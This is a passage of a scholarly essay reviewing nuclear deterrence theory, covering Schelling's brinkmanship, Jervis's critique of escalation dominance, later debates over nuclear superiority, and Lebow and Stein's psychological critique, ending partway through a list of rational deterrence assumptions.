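# Critiques and extensions of Schelling's brinkmanship: Jervis, Lebow and the deterrence debate

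## The problem of credible nuclear threats and Schelling's answer

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening enough harm to make it not worth taking. The practice is old, but most of the theory dates from the two decades after 1945, when American strategists tried to work out what nuclear weapons were useful for once the Soviet Union had them too. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the best-known account of how a state can draw bargaining power from the risk of a war it would never choose to fight. The state uses brinkmanship, deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first. Scholars have argued over it ever since. The political scientist Robert Jervis made shared risk the centre of a general theory of nuclear politics. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein doubted that real leaders respond to threats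 as the theory expects, and Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour's *Perfect Deterrence* (2000) tried to explain deterrence without relying on chance at all.

Schelling set out to solve a problem that arises from mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Each side can then inflict losses greater than anything its opponent could hope to gain from war. But a threat deters only if it is credible, meaning that the target believes the threatener would carry it out, and carrying out this one would be suicidal. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, adds a second puzzle. If both sides have the same destructive power, why do their arsenals not cancel out, leaving neither able to coerce the other?

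Threats made in defence of the homeland are easier to believe. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling remarked that no one seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would strike Russia for the sake of France. He conceded that many territories are not worth a war. Most disputes between great powers are over stakes smaller than their own survival, so a theory that covered only the homeland would leave out nearly every actual crisis.

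### Chicken and critical risk

Theorists usually present the problem with the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve is disgraced. Two states, A and B, each choose to yield or defy. Zagare and Kilgour rank the four outcomes for each side from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| | B yields | B defies |
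|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 (status quo) | 2, 4 (B wins) |
| **A defies** | 4, 2 (A wins) | 1, 1 (war) |

Suppose A threatens to fight if B defies, and B defies anyway. A now gets 2 by yielding and 1 by fighting, so a rational A yields. B can work this out in advance and has no reason to believe the threat. The same reasoning applies if B makes the threat, so neither side can frighten the other by announcing that it will fight. Neither side can be sure what to do, since each does best by defying if the other yields and by yielding if the other defies.

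Daniel Ellsberg, in a lecture of March 1959 that the RAND Corporation reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), started from the same built-in implausibility of threats that are costly to carry out. His model brings in uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will defy. If A yields, it gets 3 with probability 1 − *p* and 2 with probability *p*, which comes to 3 − *p*. If A defies, it gets 4 with probability 1 − *p* and 1 with probability *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. The two are equal when

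3 − *p* = 4 − 3*p*, so *p* = 1/2.

This is A's critical risk, the highest probability of disaster at which it still prefers standing firm to yielding. Zagare and Kilgour credit the model to Ellsberg and take their method of calculation from a formula Jervis published in 1972. In their example, *p* = 0.4, yielding is worth 2.6 and defying is worth 2.8, so A should defy.

The figure of one half deserves little weight because it comes from treating ranks as if they measured how good or bad each outcome is. A ranking cannot show that war is hundreds of times worse than a humiliation. If war is scored −997 instead of 1 and the other numbers stay the same, defying is worth 4 − 1,001*p*, and the critical risk drops to one in a thousand. More generally, the critical risk is the gain from winning rather than keeping the status quo, divided by the sum of that gain and the extra loss from fighting rather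 than yielding. A worse war makes this fraction smaller but never zero. A state that would refuse a certain nuclear war over Berlin might therefore rationally accept a small chance of one. Other things being equal, the side with the higher critical risk should win.

### A risk that neither side controls

The Chicken calculation does not explain where the danger comes from, because *p* is only A's guess about what B will choose, and choosing war remains irrational for B. Schelling located the uncertainty in events rather than in B's choice. A threat that leaves something to chance is a threat to create a risk of disaster that the threatener does not fully control. Schelling insisted that the final decision must lie partly outside the threatener's control. A government that says it *may* retaliate, as it sees fit, keeps the power to decide, and its opponent will guess that it would decide against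 suicide.

Schelling thought that crises create plenty of such risk through false alarms, mechanical failures, panic, misreadings of the other side's intentions, and subordinates acting on delegated authority. His argument did not require foolish leaders, since even a cool-headed government may decide differently depending on who happens to be in the room and which studies are finished.

Schelling illustrates the idea with two climbers roped together near a chasm. The brink is a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm and is irregular enough that nobody can say exactly how likely a slip is at any point. If it were the sharp edge of a cliff, a climber could stand there safely and threaten to jump, but the other would not believe him. On the slope, a climber can step down without choosing to fall, yet the step makes it more likely that both will fall, however hard he tries to keep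 his footing. His companion has seen him take the step and does not have to believe he is willing to die. The companion can stop the descent by giving way.

Schelling applied this to the defence of Western Europe, where American troops were supposed to act as a trip wire that would bring the United States into any war. He preferred to think of a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the odds of general war rising as the attacker moved from one to the next. In his view, an armoured column sent towards a blockaded Berlin could put pressure on Moscow even if it had no prospect of winning, because it would raise the risk of a war that both sides badly wanted to avoid and might be unable to prevent. Threatening a limited risk is also less dangerous if the West has misjudged its opponent. If the opponent presses on regardless, a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war still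 leaves odds of nineteen to one of escaping it.

Schelling explained why a state might threaten a risk of war rather than certain war, which ought to frighten more. With an ordinary deterrent threat, he pointed out, threatening more than necessary is mostly harmless, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. It becomes a problem when the danger starts before the other side has had time to comply. He imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. For some interval both of them may die, even if the hitchhiker means to obey.

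Schelling put this into algebra. Let π be the probability of disaster if the target defies. The target gets 1 by defying unharmed, 0 by complying and −X in a disaster, so it complies only if (1 − π) − πX is below 0, that is, if

π > 1/(1 + X).

The threatener gets 1 if the target complies, 0 if it makes no threat and −Y in a disaster. Suppose that the disaster may also happen inadvertently, with probability *a*π, although the target is complying. The threat is then worth (1 − *a*π) − *a*πY, which is positive only if

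π < 1/(*a*(1 + Y)).

π has both a lower and an upper limit. If X and Y are both 999 and *a* is one tenth (numbers chosen here for illustration), π must lie between 0.1% and 1%. Threatening certain disaster would be worth −99 to the threatener, compared with 0 for making no threat. Schelling concluded that in such cases the small risk is "a superior and necessary alternative" to the large one.

A crisis between two states that can both do this becomes a competition in risk-taking, an idea Schelling developed in *Arms and Influence*. In Powell's description, each side repeatedly chooses between quitting and holding on a little longer at a somewhat higher risk, until one finds the danger too great or both lose control of events. Neither side has to be bold for this to happen, and Powell complains that the political scientist Richard Betts and the historian Marc Trachtenberg both took brinkmanship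 to mean an appetite for risk, although their own findings fit the theory well enough. Trachtenberg concluded that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 believed nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, accepted some risk of it, and consciously manipulated that risk to affect Soviet options. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) built a numerical model of the same crisis and found that it came very close to the brink. Trachtenberg's evidence is good on what officials believed but weaker on whether the danger was as large as they supposed.

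Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes a memorandum on Berlin that Schelling wrote in July 1961 and that President John F. Kennedy read later that month. Schelling advised that any nuclear use should aim to raise the level of risk facing the Soviet leadership, and that destroying targets should be incidental. Gavin reads him as recommending readiness for a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought this "a mug's game". If one side used three weapons, the other might use six, the first would reply with twelve, and sooner or later somebody would decide that the point was to strike first with everything. This is a serious objection, and it holds even if nobody's nerve is in doubt, because a step large enough to impress the adversary may also give him a reason to attack. Gavin rightly sees a tension with *Strategy and Arms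 Control*, the book in which Schelling and Morton Halperin argued at about the same time for making nuclear war less likely. But the two positions also depend on each other, since a state can sensibly take small risks only if neither side would gain much by shooting first.

### Commitment and feigned irrationality

Readers often confuse brinkmanship with two other devices that Schelling discussed. One of them, commitment, is the older idea in his work. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later recollection, he traced it to the idea that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself, as when an army burns the bridges behind it. In Chicken, a driver who visibly locks his steering wheel leaves the other to choose between swerving, with a payoff of 2, and crashing, with a payoff of 1. His threat to drive straight ahead is credible because he can no longer swerve.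 But the two will crash if the other driver has also locked his wheel or was not looking.

Someone who feigns irrationality can still choose whether to carry out a threat, but tries to change what the opponent believes about the person choosing. Ellsberg listed this among the techniques for making a threat plausible, alongside binding oneself and putting up forfeits, and observed that Hitler had done so by actually being irrational. The drawback is that the opponent may realize the irrationality is feigned.

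A climber on the slope needs neither device. His companion can know that he is sane, and he can remain free to climb back up. Schelling allowed that it may make sense to keep an enemy guessing, as long as the enemy is not guessing about one's motivation. In practice, commitment and risk can be combined. Schelling's purest illustration is a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, starts a total war if it hits the wrong combination, and cannot stop until the Russians comply. Whoever sets the box down is irrevocably committed, but only to a risk of war. He admitted in a footnote that if the risk is reversible, the opponent may hold out in the hope that the initiator will lose his nerve first.

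### An illustrative contest

In an invented example, A and B would each lose 1,000 in a war. A would lose 10 by yielding and B would lose 4, while a side that prevails keeps what it has. Neither would choose war over yielding. But standing firm at a risk *r* of war has an expected loss of only 1,000*r*, so A will tolerate a risk of up to 10/1,000, or 1%, and B a risk of up to 4/1,000, or 0.4%. If A takes a step that exposes both to a 0.6% chance of war, the expected loss is 6 for each. That is less than A would lose by yielding but more than B would, so B yields, even if it is sure that A would back down if war did not break out.

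In Powell's general formula, a state's resolve is (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*), where *w* is its gain from prevailing, *s* its loss from submitting and *d* its loss from disaster. The example sets *w* at zero. If B instead stood to gain 8 by prevailing, its limit would rise to 12/1,008, or about 1.2%, and B would become the more resolute side without acquiring any weapons.

If both sides knew all these figures, B would see that A would outlast it and would give way at once, so A would never need to take its step. This is why Powell holds that brinkmanship crises occur only when it is uncertain which side is more resolute. Uncertainty also makes it easy for a side to go further than it intended. Two successive steps of 0.6% add up to a risk of about 1.2%, more than A would have accepted at the outset. But once A has survived the first step, it faces a fresh risk of only 0.6%, and by the same arithmetic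 the second step looks acceptable too.

The example leaves three questions open. The first is whether military advantage changes the contest. The sums include no arsenals, only a loss from war that is the same for both sides, and Powell himself observes that standard accounts of brinkmanship largely assume away the balance of military strength. The second is whether leaders perceive and weigh risk in this way. Leaders in a crisis have no exact figure such as 0.6% to work with, and they differ, as McDermott stresses, in their tolerance of risk and their self-control. The third is who or what carries out the threat. Powell notes that Schelling offered no systematic evidence that events could run out of control as his theory requires, although later research on accidents and on the command of nuclear forces has provided much of it. If war can start only through someone's deliberate choice, that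 person faces the same choice between 2 and 1 that made the original threat not credible.

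## Jervis: why shared risk matters more than nuclear superiority

By the late 1970s, Washington faced the practical question of whether military advantage changes a contest in risk-taking. The Soviet Union could destroy the United States in retaliation, and NATO governments believed that the Soviet bloc's armies were stronger than their own. If those armies attacked Western Europe, the United States would probably have had to use nuclear weapons first. American planners tried to make that threat believable with what they called the countervailing strategy. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that they had misunderstood what nuclear weapons do.

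### The case for escalation dominance

Jervis (1984) summarized the strategy in *The Madness beyond MAD*, an article he drew from the book. (MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the usual name for mutual vulnerability between the superpowers.) Planners assumed that deterring the Soviets meant denying them military advantage from any aggression, so the United States had to be ready to block Soviet force at every level. This called for counterforce, or targeting the enemy's weapons and armies. Miller (1980), in *What is Nuclear Superiority?*, noted the emphasis on counterforce in President Jimmy Carter's Directive 59, and Jervis thought Ronald Reagan's policy was essentially the same as Carter's. Jervis accepted that the planners wanted to deter wars and rejected the charge that they were looking for one to fight.

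The planners started from the same credibility problem as Schelling. If a president had no limited response that worked, the Soviets could attack at whatever level they were stronger and leave him to choose between surrender and suicide. They concluded that the United States needed forces that could stop the Soviets at each level, from a tank battle in Germany to strikes on missile silos. The Soviets would then gain nothing by escalating when they were losing, because they would lose at the next level too. Strategists call this military advantage at every level escalation dominance. Colin Gray and Keith Payne, in a 1980 article that War on the Rocks quotes, wanted American forces to deny the Soviets "any plausible hope of success at any level of strategic conflict".

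### Jervis's reply

The argument for escalation dominance works only if a war will reliably stay at the level where one side is ahead. Jervis argued that it won't, because the losing side can escalate deliberately and either side can lose control of events. When each side can destroy the other, neither can win a war that reaches the highest level. A Soviet general who expects to win a tank battle therefore still has to consider how likely it is to end in the destruction of Moscow, which he can't judge from his advantage in tanks.

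Schelling suggested in *Arms and Influence* that military superiority gives some help in a competition in risk-taking. Jervis pointed out that Schelling gave no argument for this and took the opposite line a few pages later, writing that if a clash between a squad and a division can lead to unintended war, then "their potencies are equal in respect of the threats that count". Jervis followed this second view to its conclusion, that the side readier to run risks can prevail even if it is militarily weaker. He expected that side usually to be the defender of the status quo. A defender tends to value what it holds more than the challenger values taking it, the challenger has to make the first dangerous move, and even a modest demand makes the defender wonder where the demands will stop.

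Jervis called the planners' mistake "conventionalization", the use of pre-nuclear ideas to understand a nuclear world. Destroying as much of the enemy's force as possible used to protect one's own country, but it no longer does if the surviving weapons can still destroy one's society. He found the same mistake in Gray and in Paul Nitze, who judged victory by which side would be better placed after a nuclear war, even though a state could win by that standard and still bitterly regret having fought.

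One of several objections was that Soviet beliefs mattered more than American logic, so if Moscow thought superiority counted, Washington had to have it. Jervis answered that such arguments perpetuate themselves, with each side arming because it thinks arms impress the other. Thirty years after Jervis's second book on the subject, Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* introduced reappraisals by four scholars and a reply by Jervis. In that reply he gave more ground, accepting that if limited nuclear options did impress Soviet leaders, the options had political value even though using them might have been disastrous.

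James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, had asked why new American weapons would be dangerous as well as wasteful if mutual vulnerability is so robust that inequalities in weapons hardly matter. Jervis admitted that he had not given this question his full attention. His best available answer is that the weapons might change what leaders believe. He feared that pursuing dominance would encourage arms races and an unwarranted faith that force could be kept under control. A president with that faith might start a conflict he could not stop.

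Officials also had to think about what they would do if deterrence failed. Jervis conceded that a theorist could easily say that limited options served only to generate risk, while officials felt a duty to bring the country through a war as well as possible. That duty explains why they wanted the weapons, but it does not show that the weapons would have worked.

Jervis had doubts about Schelling too, and remarked in a 1979 review of deterrence theory that some of Schelling's tactics run "contrary to common sense". This is a problem for a theory of how states behave, because a leader who finds a tactic absurd will probably not use it and may not recognize it when an opponent does. It is also hard to judge which steps are risky. The strategist Bernard Brodie saw no reason to think that going from one division to thirty in a European war was less dangerous than introducing tactical nuclear weapons.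 Jervis disagreed, but admitted that everyone had to rely heavily on intuition here. Two governments with different intuitions could each think the other had taken the reckless step.

### The stability-instability paradox

In 1965 Glenn Snyder, another early deterrence theorist, had described a problem that seemed to favour the planners. If both sides know that neither can disarm the other with a first strike, they may feel less inhibited about starting a conventional war, or even about using nuclear weapons in a limited way. The idea that stability between strategic nuclear forces may permit violence at lower levels is called the stability-instability paradox. Taken to its limit, it implies that two secure nuclear arsenals cancel out and that the side with the better army can attack as if neither existed.

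Jervis accepted the logic but rejected the limit, because the chance of escalation is never zero. A state might fire a few weapons deliberately, or fire some by accident. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that conquering West Germany is worth 5 to Moscow and a general nuclear war would cost it 1,000. If the Soviet army is certain to win on the ground, the invasion is worth

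5(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*,

where *p* is the chance of general war. The value falls below zero once *p* exceeds about 0.5%. Now let NATO strengthen its defences until the invasion has only an even chance of success, with failure worth nothing. The limit drops to about 0.25%. If Soviet leaders put *p* at 5%, they would not attack in either case, and the extra defences add nothing.

But at *p* = 0.3%, the defences determine whether an attack is worthwhile. Charles Glaser, a leading writer on nuclear strategy and one of the four reviewers, thought Jervis went a bit too far in calling the ability to defeat an attack at a lower level "neither necessary nor terribly helpful". Glaser was right, because Jervis's conclusion holds only if leaders think the risk of escalation is well above the level at which the prize stops being worth it, and nobody can measure either the risk or that level.

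The paradox also meant that anyone relying on nuclear weapons to protect allies needed some risk of inadvertent war. Stability made a war less likely to start by mistake, but too much of it might stop the Soviets from worrying about one. Jervis observed that if there were almost no incentive to strike first, a superpower would have to behave particularly recklessly to gain bargaining leverage.

The evidence from the Kargil conflict of 1999 is hard to interpret. Pakistan sent troops in unmarked uniforms across the Line of Control in Kashmir, a year after it and India had tested nuclear weapons. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, reports that the political scientist Mark Bell thinks a more robust nuclear posture emboldened Pakistan. William d'Ambruoso, in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!*, a 2021 conference paper, stresses that the troops were few and disguised, and infers that India's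 army and nuclear weapons deterred bolder action. These views can both be right. The case fits the moderate form of the paradox, in which nuclear weapons permit some fighting but also limit it, and counts against the extreme form.

### From an argument to a set of predictions

*The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* mainly attacked a policy. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Jervis described what world politics should look like if he was right. The superpowers should be at peace, and crises should be rare. Neither side should be eager to push a bargaining advantage to the limit. The status quo should be fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes should not depend much on either the nuclear or the conventional balance.

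These predictions follow from the reply to escalation dominance. The two sides should stay at peace because both would lose a general war, and any war between them might become one. Crises should be rare because a challenger can expect to face a defender who cares more. Jervis strengthened this argument with the psychological finding that people usually feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The last prediction follows because a larger arsenal does not remove the danger of general war. In a passage of the book that Kirkus Reviews quoted, he attributed restraint more to "the prospect of fighting the war" than to the possibility of losing it.

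The long peace between the superpowers is consistent with the first prediction, but it has other possible causes. The political scientist John Mueller argued in the 1980s that nuclear weapons were not essential to the period's stability. Jervis himself thought that both superpowers already had what mattered most to them, which would favor peace with or without the bomb. His predictions about crises and the military balance are easier to test, because crises occurred and the balance changed.

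### Did the superpowers believe it?

The superpowers went on competing as though an advantage were worth having. Nina Tannenwald, another reviewer, lists American efforts to escape vulnerability, including Reagan's pursuit of missile defence and George W. Bush's withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that restricted it. Jervis had explained such behaviour as conventionalization. Tannenwald asks how there can have been a nuclear revolution if policymakers acted as though there had not been one. Jervis acknowledged a tension between describing what states do and prescribing what they should do. He said he had played it down in 1989 partly because admitting that officials rejected his theory would have made it harder to persuade them.

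Two books published in 2020 offered an explanation less favourable to Jervis, arguing that the competition was rational. Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* used declassified records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* combined a study of nuclear postures with technical modelling. By Avey's account, both books argue that the ability of nuclear forces to survive an attack has varied over time. Jervis had assumed that a superpower with a secure retaliatory force could easily keep it. If it could not, it made sense for each side to try to deprive the other of such a force and to protect its own. Green found that American negotiators used arms control to restrain the Soviet advantage in numbers while improving the American position in quality. Lieber and Press add that better accuracy, sensors and data processing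 are making retaliatory forces less secure today. They also argue that a small, vulnerable arsenal may deter an attack in peacetime but invite one once war has begun, because the enemy then has a strong reason to destroy it.

The Soviet evidence is the most damaging to Jervis. Austin Long, who had worked on it with Green, cites an American intelligence review which found that the Soviet force of the late 1970s, with more than 7,000 strategic weapons, was highly vulnerable to surprise attack. In the 1980s a senior adviser to the Soviet defence ministry estimated that the country's land-based missiles could hit 80 targets in retaliation, against a calculated requirement of 200. It was also unclear who could order retaliation if the general secretary were killed. The Soviets built Perimetr, a semi-automatic system that would permit a launch under certain conditions without further orders. Long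 concludes that mutual vulnerability is a variable, which a state can attain and later lose.

Jervis accepted much of this. He wrote that he had paid little attention to technology and had been wrong to treat Soviet submarines as clearly invulnerable. But he defended the political half of his thesis, that in bargaining and in crises leaders on both sides thought about the absolute losses they would suffer in a war and cared little about who would lose less. The figure of 80 targets gives him some support. Glaser estimates that a retaliating state must destroy somewhere between tens and a few hundred targets to bring down an enemy society, so the estimate that alarmed Soviet planners would hardly have reassured an American president. Still, Jervis left open the important possibility that the Reagan administration was willing to provoke the Soviets militarily partly because it believed American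 superiority would inhibit a dangerous response. If the documents show this, the nuclear balance affected behaviour in just the way he denied.

### The thesis repaired

Avey begins his defence by noting that the critics Green, Lieber and Press accept that major war between nuclear states has become less likely, as do Bell and Gavin, whose books of the same period he also reviews. He questions their grounds for accepting this, since the peace should be in doubt too if retaliatory forces can become vulnerable and competition is intense. Avey thinks the fear of inadvertent escalation can still explain it. The more delicate the balance and the more competitive the arsenals, the more reason leaders have to worry that a conventional war would get out of hand. He adds that the pressure to compete is strong for some nuclear states and modest for others. His defence preserves the prediction of peace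 but gives up most of the others. It also depends on the arsenals remaining somewhat dangerous, as Schelling's theory did.

D'Ambruoso tries to save more of Jervis's theory. He argues that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 despite many different leaders and doctrines, that fear keeps crises under control, that leaders learn from them, and that a moral norm against nuclear use reinforces deterrence. But he revises the theory's predictions. Jervis expected crises to be rare, while d'Ambruoso expects them to occur, end inconclusively and teach the participants something. He also thinks lower-level wars can happen, but expects states to limit them.

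D'Ambruoso tests the revised theory on the 2017 confrontation between the United States and North Korea. President Donald Trump threatened "fire and fury", and reports circulated that his administration was considering a limited strike. By June 2018 Trump had met Kim Jong Un and announced that the nuclear threat was over, although North Korea had the same weapons as before. As the revised theory predicts, the border did not move and neither side got what it most wanted. But d'Ambruoso reports that one prediction failed, because a state as vulnerable as North Korea should have found it easy to make its threats believable, and it had to work hard to do so.

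The revision is more accurate than the original but harder to refute. A prediction that crises will be rare can prove badly wrong, whereas almost any crisis that stops short of war can count as one that went nowhere. D'Ambruoso's claim that fear of losing control is "precisely why" no nuclear crisis has ever gotten out of control rests on a small number of crises, some of which may have ended well by luck. China, his best example of a state that stayed out of the competition, has also become a weaker example over time. Avey cites a 2022 Pentagon report that expected China to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

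### Does superiority win crises?

Matthew Kroenig, whose book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) inverts Jervis's title, accepts that nuclear crises are competitions in risk-taking but argues that superiority helps a state win them. A state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will accept a higher risk of one, so it can hold out longer.

This argument is sound but limited, and it fits the formula for resolve that Powell uses. In the earlier contest, A had 10 at stake and outlasted B, which had 4 at stake, because A would tolerate a risk of 1% against B's 0.4%. Suppose B now builds weapons that can destroy some of A's missiles before launch. To match A's resolve, B must cut its expected loss from 1,000 to 400. If B cuts it only to 900, its limit rises to about 0.44% and A still outlasts it. Superiority can therefore matter, but it overcomes a large difference in stakes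 only if it prevents most of the state's expected loss. Glaser, reviewing Kroenig's book, doubted that such reductions are real. He argued that after tens of nuclear explosions on major cities, differences in the size of the attack probably have little effect on the outcome, and that the usual estimates leave out fire, fallout and social collapse.

The statistical evidence is mixed. Kroenig's 2013 article examined 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. Also in 2013, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 that demanded a change in the target's behaviour, and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than other states. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) cites Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book for the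 finding that states with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded in 16% of coercive attempts, compared with 33% for states without nuclear weapons.

A state can win one of Kroenig's crises by defending what it has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann study attempts to make another state give way. Nuclear superiority might help with the first but not the second. The gap between 16% and 33% also does not prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, since nuclear states may make harder demands. Kroenig's sample has only 20 crises, so a few disputed judgments can change the result. Jervis objected that Kroenig's measures of the nuclear balance were too crude and that some of the confrontations in the sample never came near nuclear war.

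The dispute still has practical consequences. In 2023 a congressional commission that included Kroenig called for an American nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both, to deal with Russia and China together. Rebeccah Heinrichs, in *Relearning Escalation Dynamics to Win the New Cold War*, wants the United States to convince its adversaries that they cannot "out-escalate" it. Preble and Ruiz reply that a force able to retaliate after any attack is sufficient and that more weapons give only the illusion of leverage. They are wrong to see a contradiction in Kroenig's interest in both destroying weapons and counting deaths, since destroying the enemy's weapons is how a state would try to reduce its own deaths. More seriously, they confine their case to deterring nuclear attacks on the homeland. The countervailing strategy was a response to the harder problem of protecting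 allies, where a larger arsenal might be expected to help.

Their best evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the American arsenal was far larger than the Soviet one. On the first day of the crisis, President Kennedy said of the missiles in Cuba, "What difference does it make?", since the Soviets could already blow the United States up. He later told his defense secretary that even the missiles in Cuba alone would have been "a substantial deterrent to me". During the crisis he sent his brother Robert to offer the Soviet ambassador a secret trade of the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. Jervis had already observed, in a reply to Mueller, that as more evidence emerged, the crisis looked more like a compromise and less like an American victory. A data set that records it as a win for the superior side omits what that side gave up. But Kennedy's words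 are evidence only about the leader who had the advantage. Superiority may still have influenced the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in deciding whether to withdraw his missiles.

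## Lebow and Stein: why leaders may not respond to threats as the theory expects

Schelling and Jervis both assumed that leaders who see a growing danger become readier to give way. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein looked for this pattern in historical crises and often failed to find it. They make a political, a psychological and a practical criticism. The first is that challengers often act from weakness at home or abroad, while the theory expects them to be looking for easy gains. The second is that such leaders talk themselves into believing that a challenge will work. The third is that threats are hard to communicate and can provoke the attack they are meant to prevent.

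### Brinkmanship as a type of crisis

Lebow's *Between Peace and War* (1981) compared crises from the Anglo-French confrontation at Fashoda in 1898 onwards and sorted them by how they began. In some, a government had already decided on war and wanted a pretext. Others were by-products of a war that a state was fighting or preparing for elsewhere. In the third type, which Lebow called "brinkmanship", a state challenged another's commitment because it expected the other to back down.

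Schelling meant something different by brinkmanship. His climber makes the slope more dangerous on purpose and needs his companion to notice, whereas Lebow's challenger thinks the danger is small and need not be trying to increase it.

Deterrence theorists set four conditions for an effective commitment. The defender must define it clearly, communicate it, have the means to uphold it and show the will to do so. Lebow found that the commitments challenged in his brinkmanship crises generally appeared to meet all four. In most cases the challenger had no good evidence that the defender was weak or irresolute, and most challengers eventually had to retreat or fight. Lebow blamed their poor judgement on the pressure they were under. They believed only a successful challenge would get them out of trouble at home or abroad.

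Lebow's finding depends on whether the commitments were credible. Supporters of deterrence, such as John Orme, tended to answer that the defender had carried out the strategy badly. But if every challenge counts as proof that the threat lacked credibility, no failure can count against the theory. Lebow proposed judging credibility by how the commitment would have looked to a disinterested third party. This avoids the circularity, though a historian who knows that the defender did fight may too readily conclude that the challenger should have known.

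### Egypt from 1969 to 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967. Stein studied five occasions between 1969 and 1973 on which Egyptian leaders seriously considered using force to recover it. She found that each time they thought almost exclusively about their own problems and gave little thought to what Israel had at stake. They feared the growing crisis at home and worried that détente between the superpowers would soon make military action impossible.

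By 1973 President Anwar Sadat had lost hope in diplomacy. In *Deterrence and the Cold War*, Lebow and Stein (1995) point out that he openly acknowledged Egypt's military inferiority and had no doubt that Israel would fight. He attacked anyway because he expected the military balance to get even worse. His officers planned to take the east bank of the Suez Canal by surprise, defend it with mobile missiles and press for an international ceasefire before Israel could fully mobilize.

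The psychological part of the critique fits 1969 better. Motivated bias is an error of judgement caused by a need to believe something. In that year's War of Attrition, Egypt's leaders convinced themselves that they could inflict heavy casualties along the canal without Israel escalating to stop them. Israel responded by bombing deep inside Egypt. Stein argued that they made this mistake because Egypt could neither accept the loss of the Sinai nor mount the effort needed to retake it.

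She and Lebow drew on the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. People who see no good option, and cannot postpone the choice or pass it to someone else, tend to settle on the least bad one and then exaggerate its merits. This bolstering, as Janis and Mann called it, makes leaders insensitive to warnings, and the problem spreads when subordinates learn which reports their superiors want to read. Lebow found the pattern in Germany in 1914, in Washington before China entered the Korean War in 1950, and in India before its 1962 border war with China.

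Sadat's decision in 1973 is weaker evidence of bias. Lebow thought it was wishful to expect Israel to accept the loss of the canal's east bank. But Sadat foresaw a major Israeli response and was prepared for heavy losses, so he does not seem to have ignored bad news.

The same war illustrates the practical problem. Israel bought new fighters and bombers to strengthen deterrence, but the purchase persuaded Sadat to attack sooner. Israeli leaders believed that Egypt would not attack until it could neutralize their air force. They also avoided visible defensive measures because they feared provoking a miscalculated attack. Lebow and Stein doubt that a public warning and mobilization would have helped, because Sadat had expected Israel to call up its reserves and was pleasantly surprised when it did not.

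An invented example shows how a defender can provoke an attack by arming. Suppose a challenger has a 30% chance of success, would gain 10 by succeeding and would lose 100 by failing. Attacking is worth 3 − 70, or −67. Trouble at home makes waiting worth −60, so the challenger narrowly prefers to wait. The defender then buys weapons that raise the loss from failure to 120, which lowers the value of attacking to 3 − 84, or −81. If nothing else changes, the challenger has even less reason to attack. But if the weapons also convince it that its position will keep deteriorating, the value of waiting may fall to −90, in which case it will attack.

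Every step in this example is rational. The political and practical parts of the critique therefore show that theorists left important losses out of the calculation, a serious but fixable fault. Only motivated bias challenges the assumption that leaders calculate properly.

### Jervis on misperception

Jervis was closer to Lebow and Stein than his theory of the nuclear revolution might suggest. The three published *Psychology and Deterrence* in 1985, and Jervis's winter 1982–83 article, *Deterrence and Perception*, had already described several ways a threat can fail. One is that the target may not see the threatened punishment as a punishment. When President Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property, both sides began harassing Americans because they thought an intervention would help them.

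A target can also believe the threat but misjudge the war that would follow. Japan's leaders had no doubt in 1941 that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, but many expected it to fight a limited war and then settle. To deter them, Washington would have had to convince them that it would keep fighting after early defeats, and it never saw the need to do so. Jervis also agreed that defenders tend to overlook how bad the alternatives to fighting seem to the other side.

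But misperception can also make deterrence work. In the 1930s the British overestimated by a factor of 25 the damage each ton of German bombs would do, and they wrongly thought Hitler had built his air force to destroy their cities. Jervis explained this as motivated error. The Royal Air Force owed its independence to the idea that bombing wins wars. Appeasers could use the estimates to argue that war would be too destructive, while their opponents could use them to demand rearmament. Britain was thus deterred far more than Germany had intended. Lebow and Stein mostly studied failures of deterrence, where such errors are unlikely to appear.

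### The dispute of 1989–90

The choice of cases became the main issue in a symposium that the journal *World Politics* published in January 1989. Lebow and Stein (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory*, listed four assumptions that deterrence theorists generally make about a state that might start a conflict:

- its leaders are instrumentally rational;
- they are willing to take risks in order to maximize gains;
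- domestic politics does not constrain them;
- they can correctly tell whether they are the defender or the challenger.

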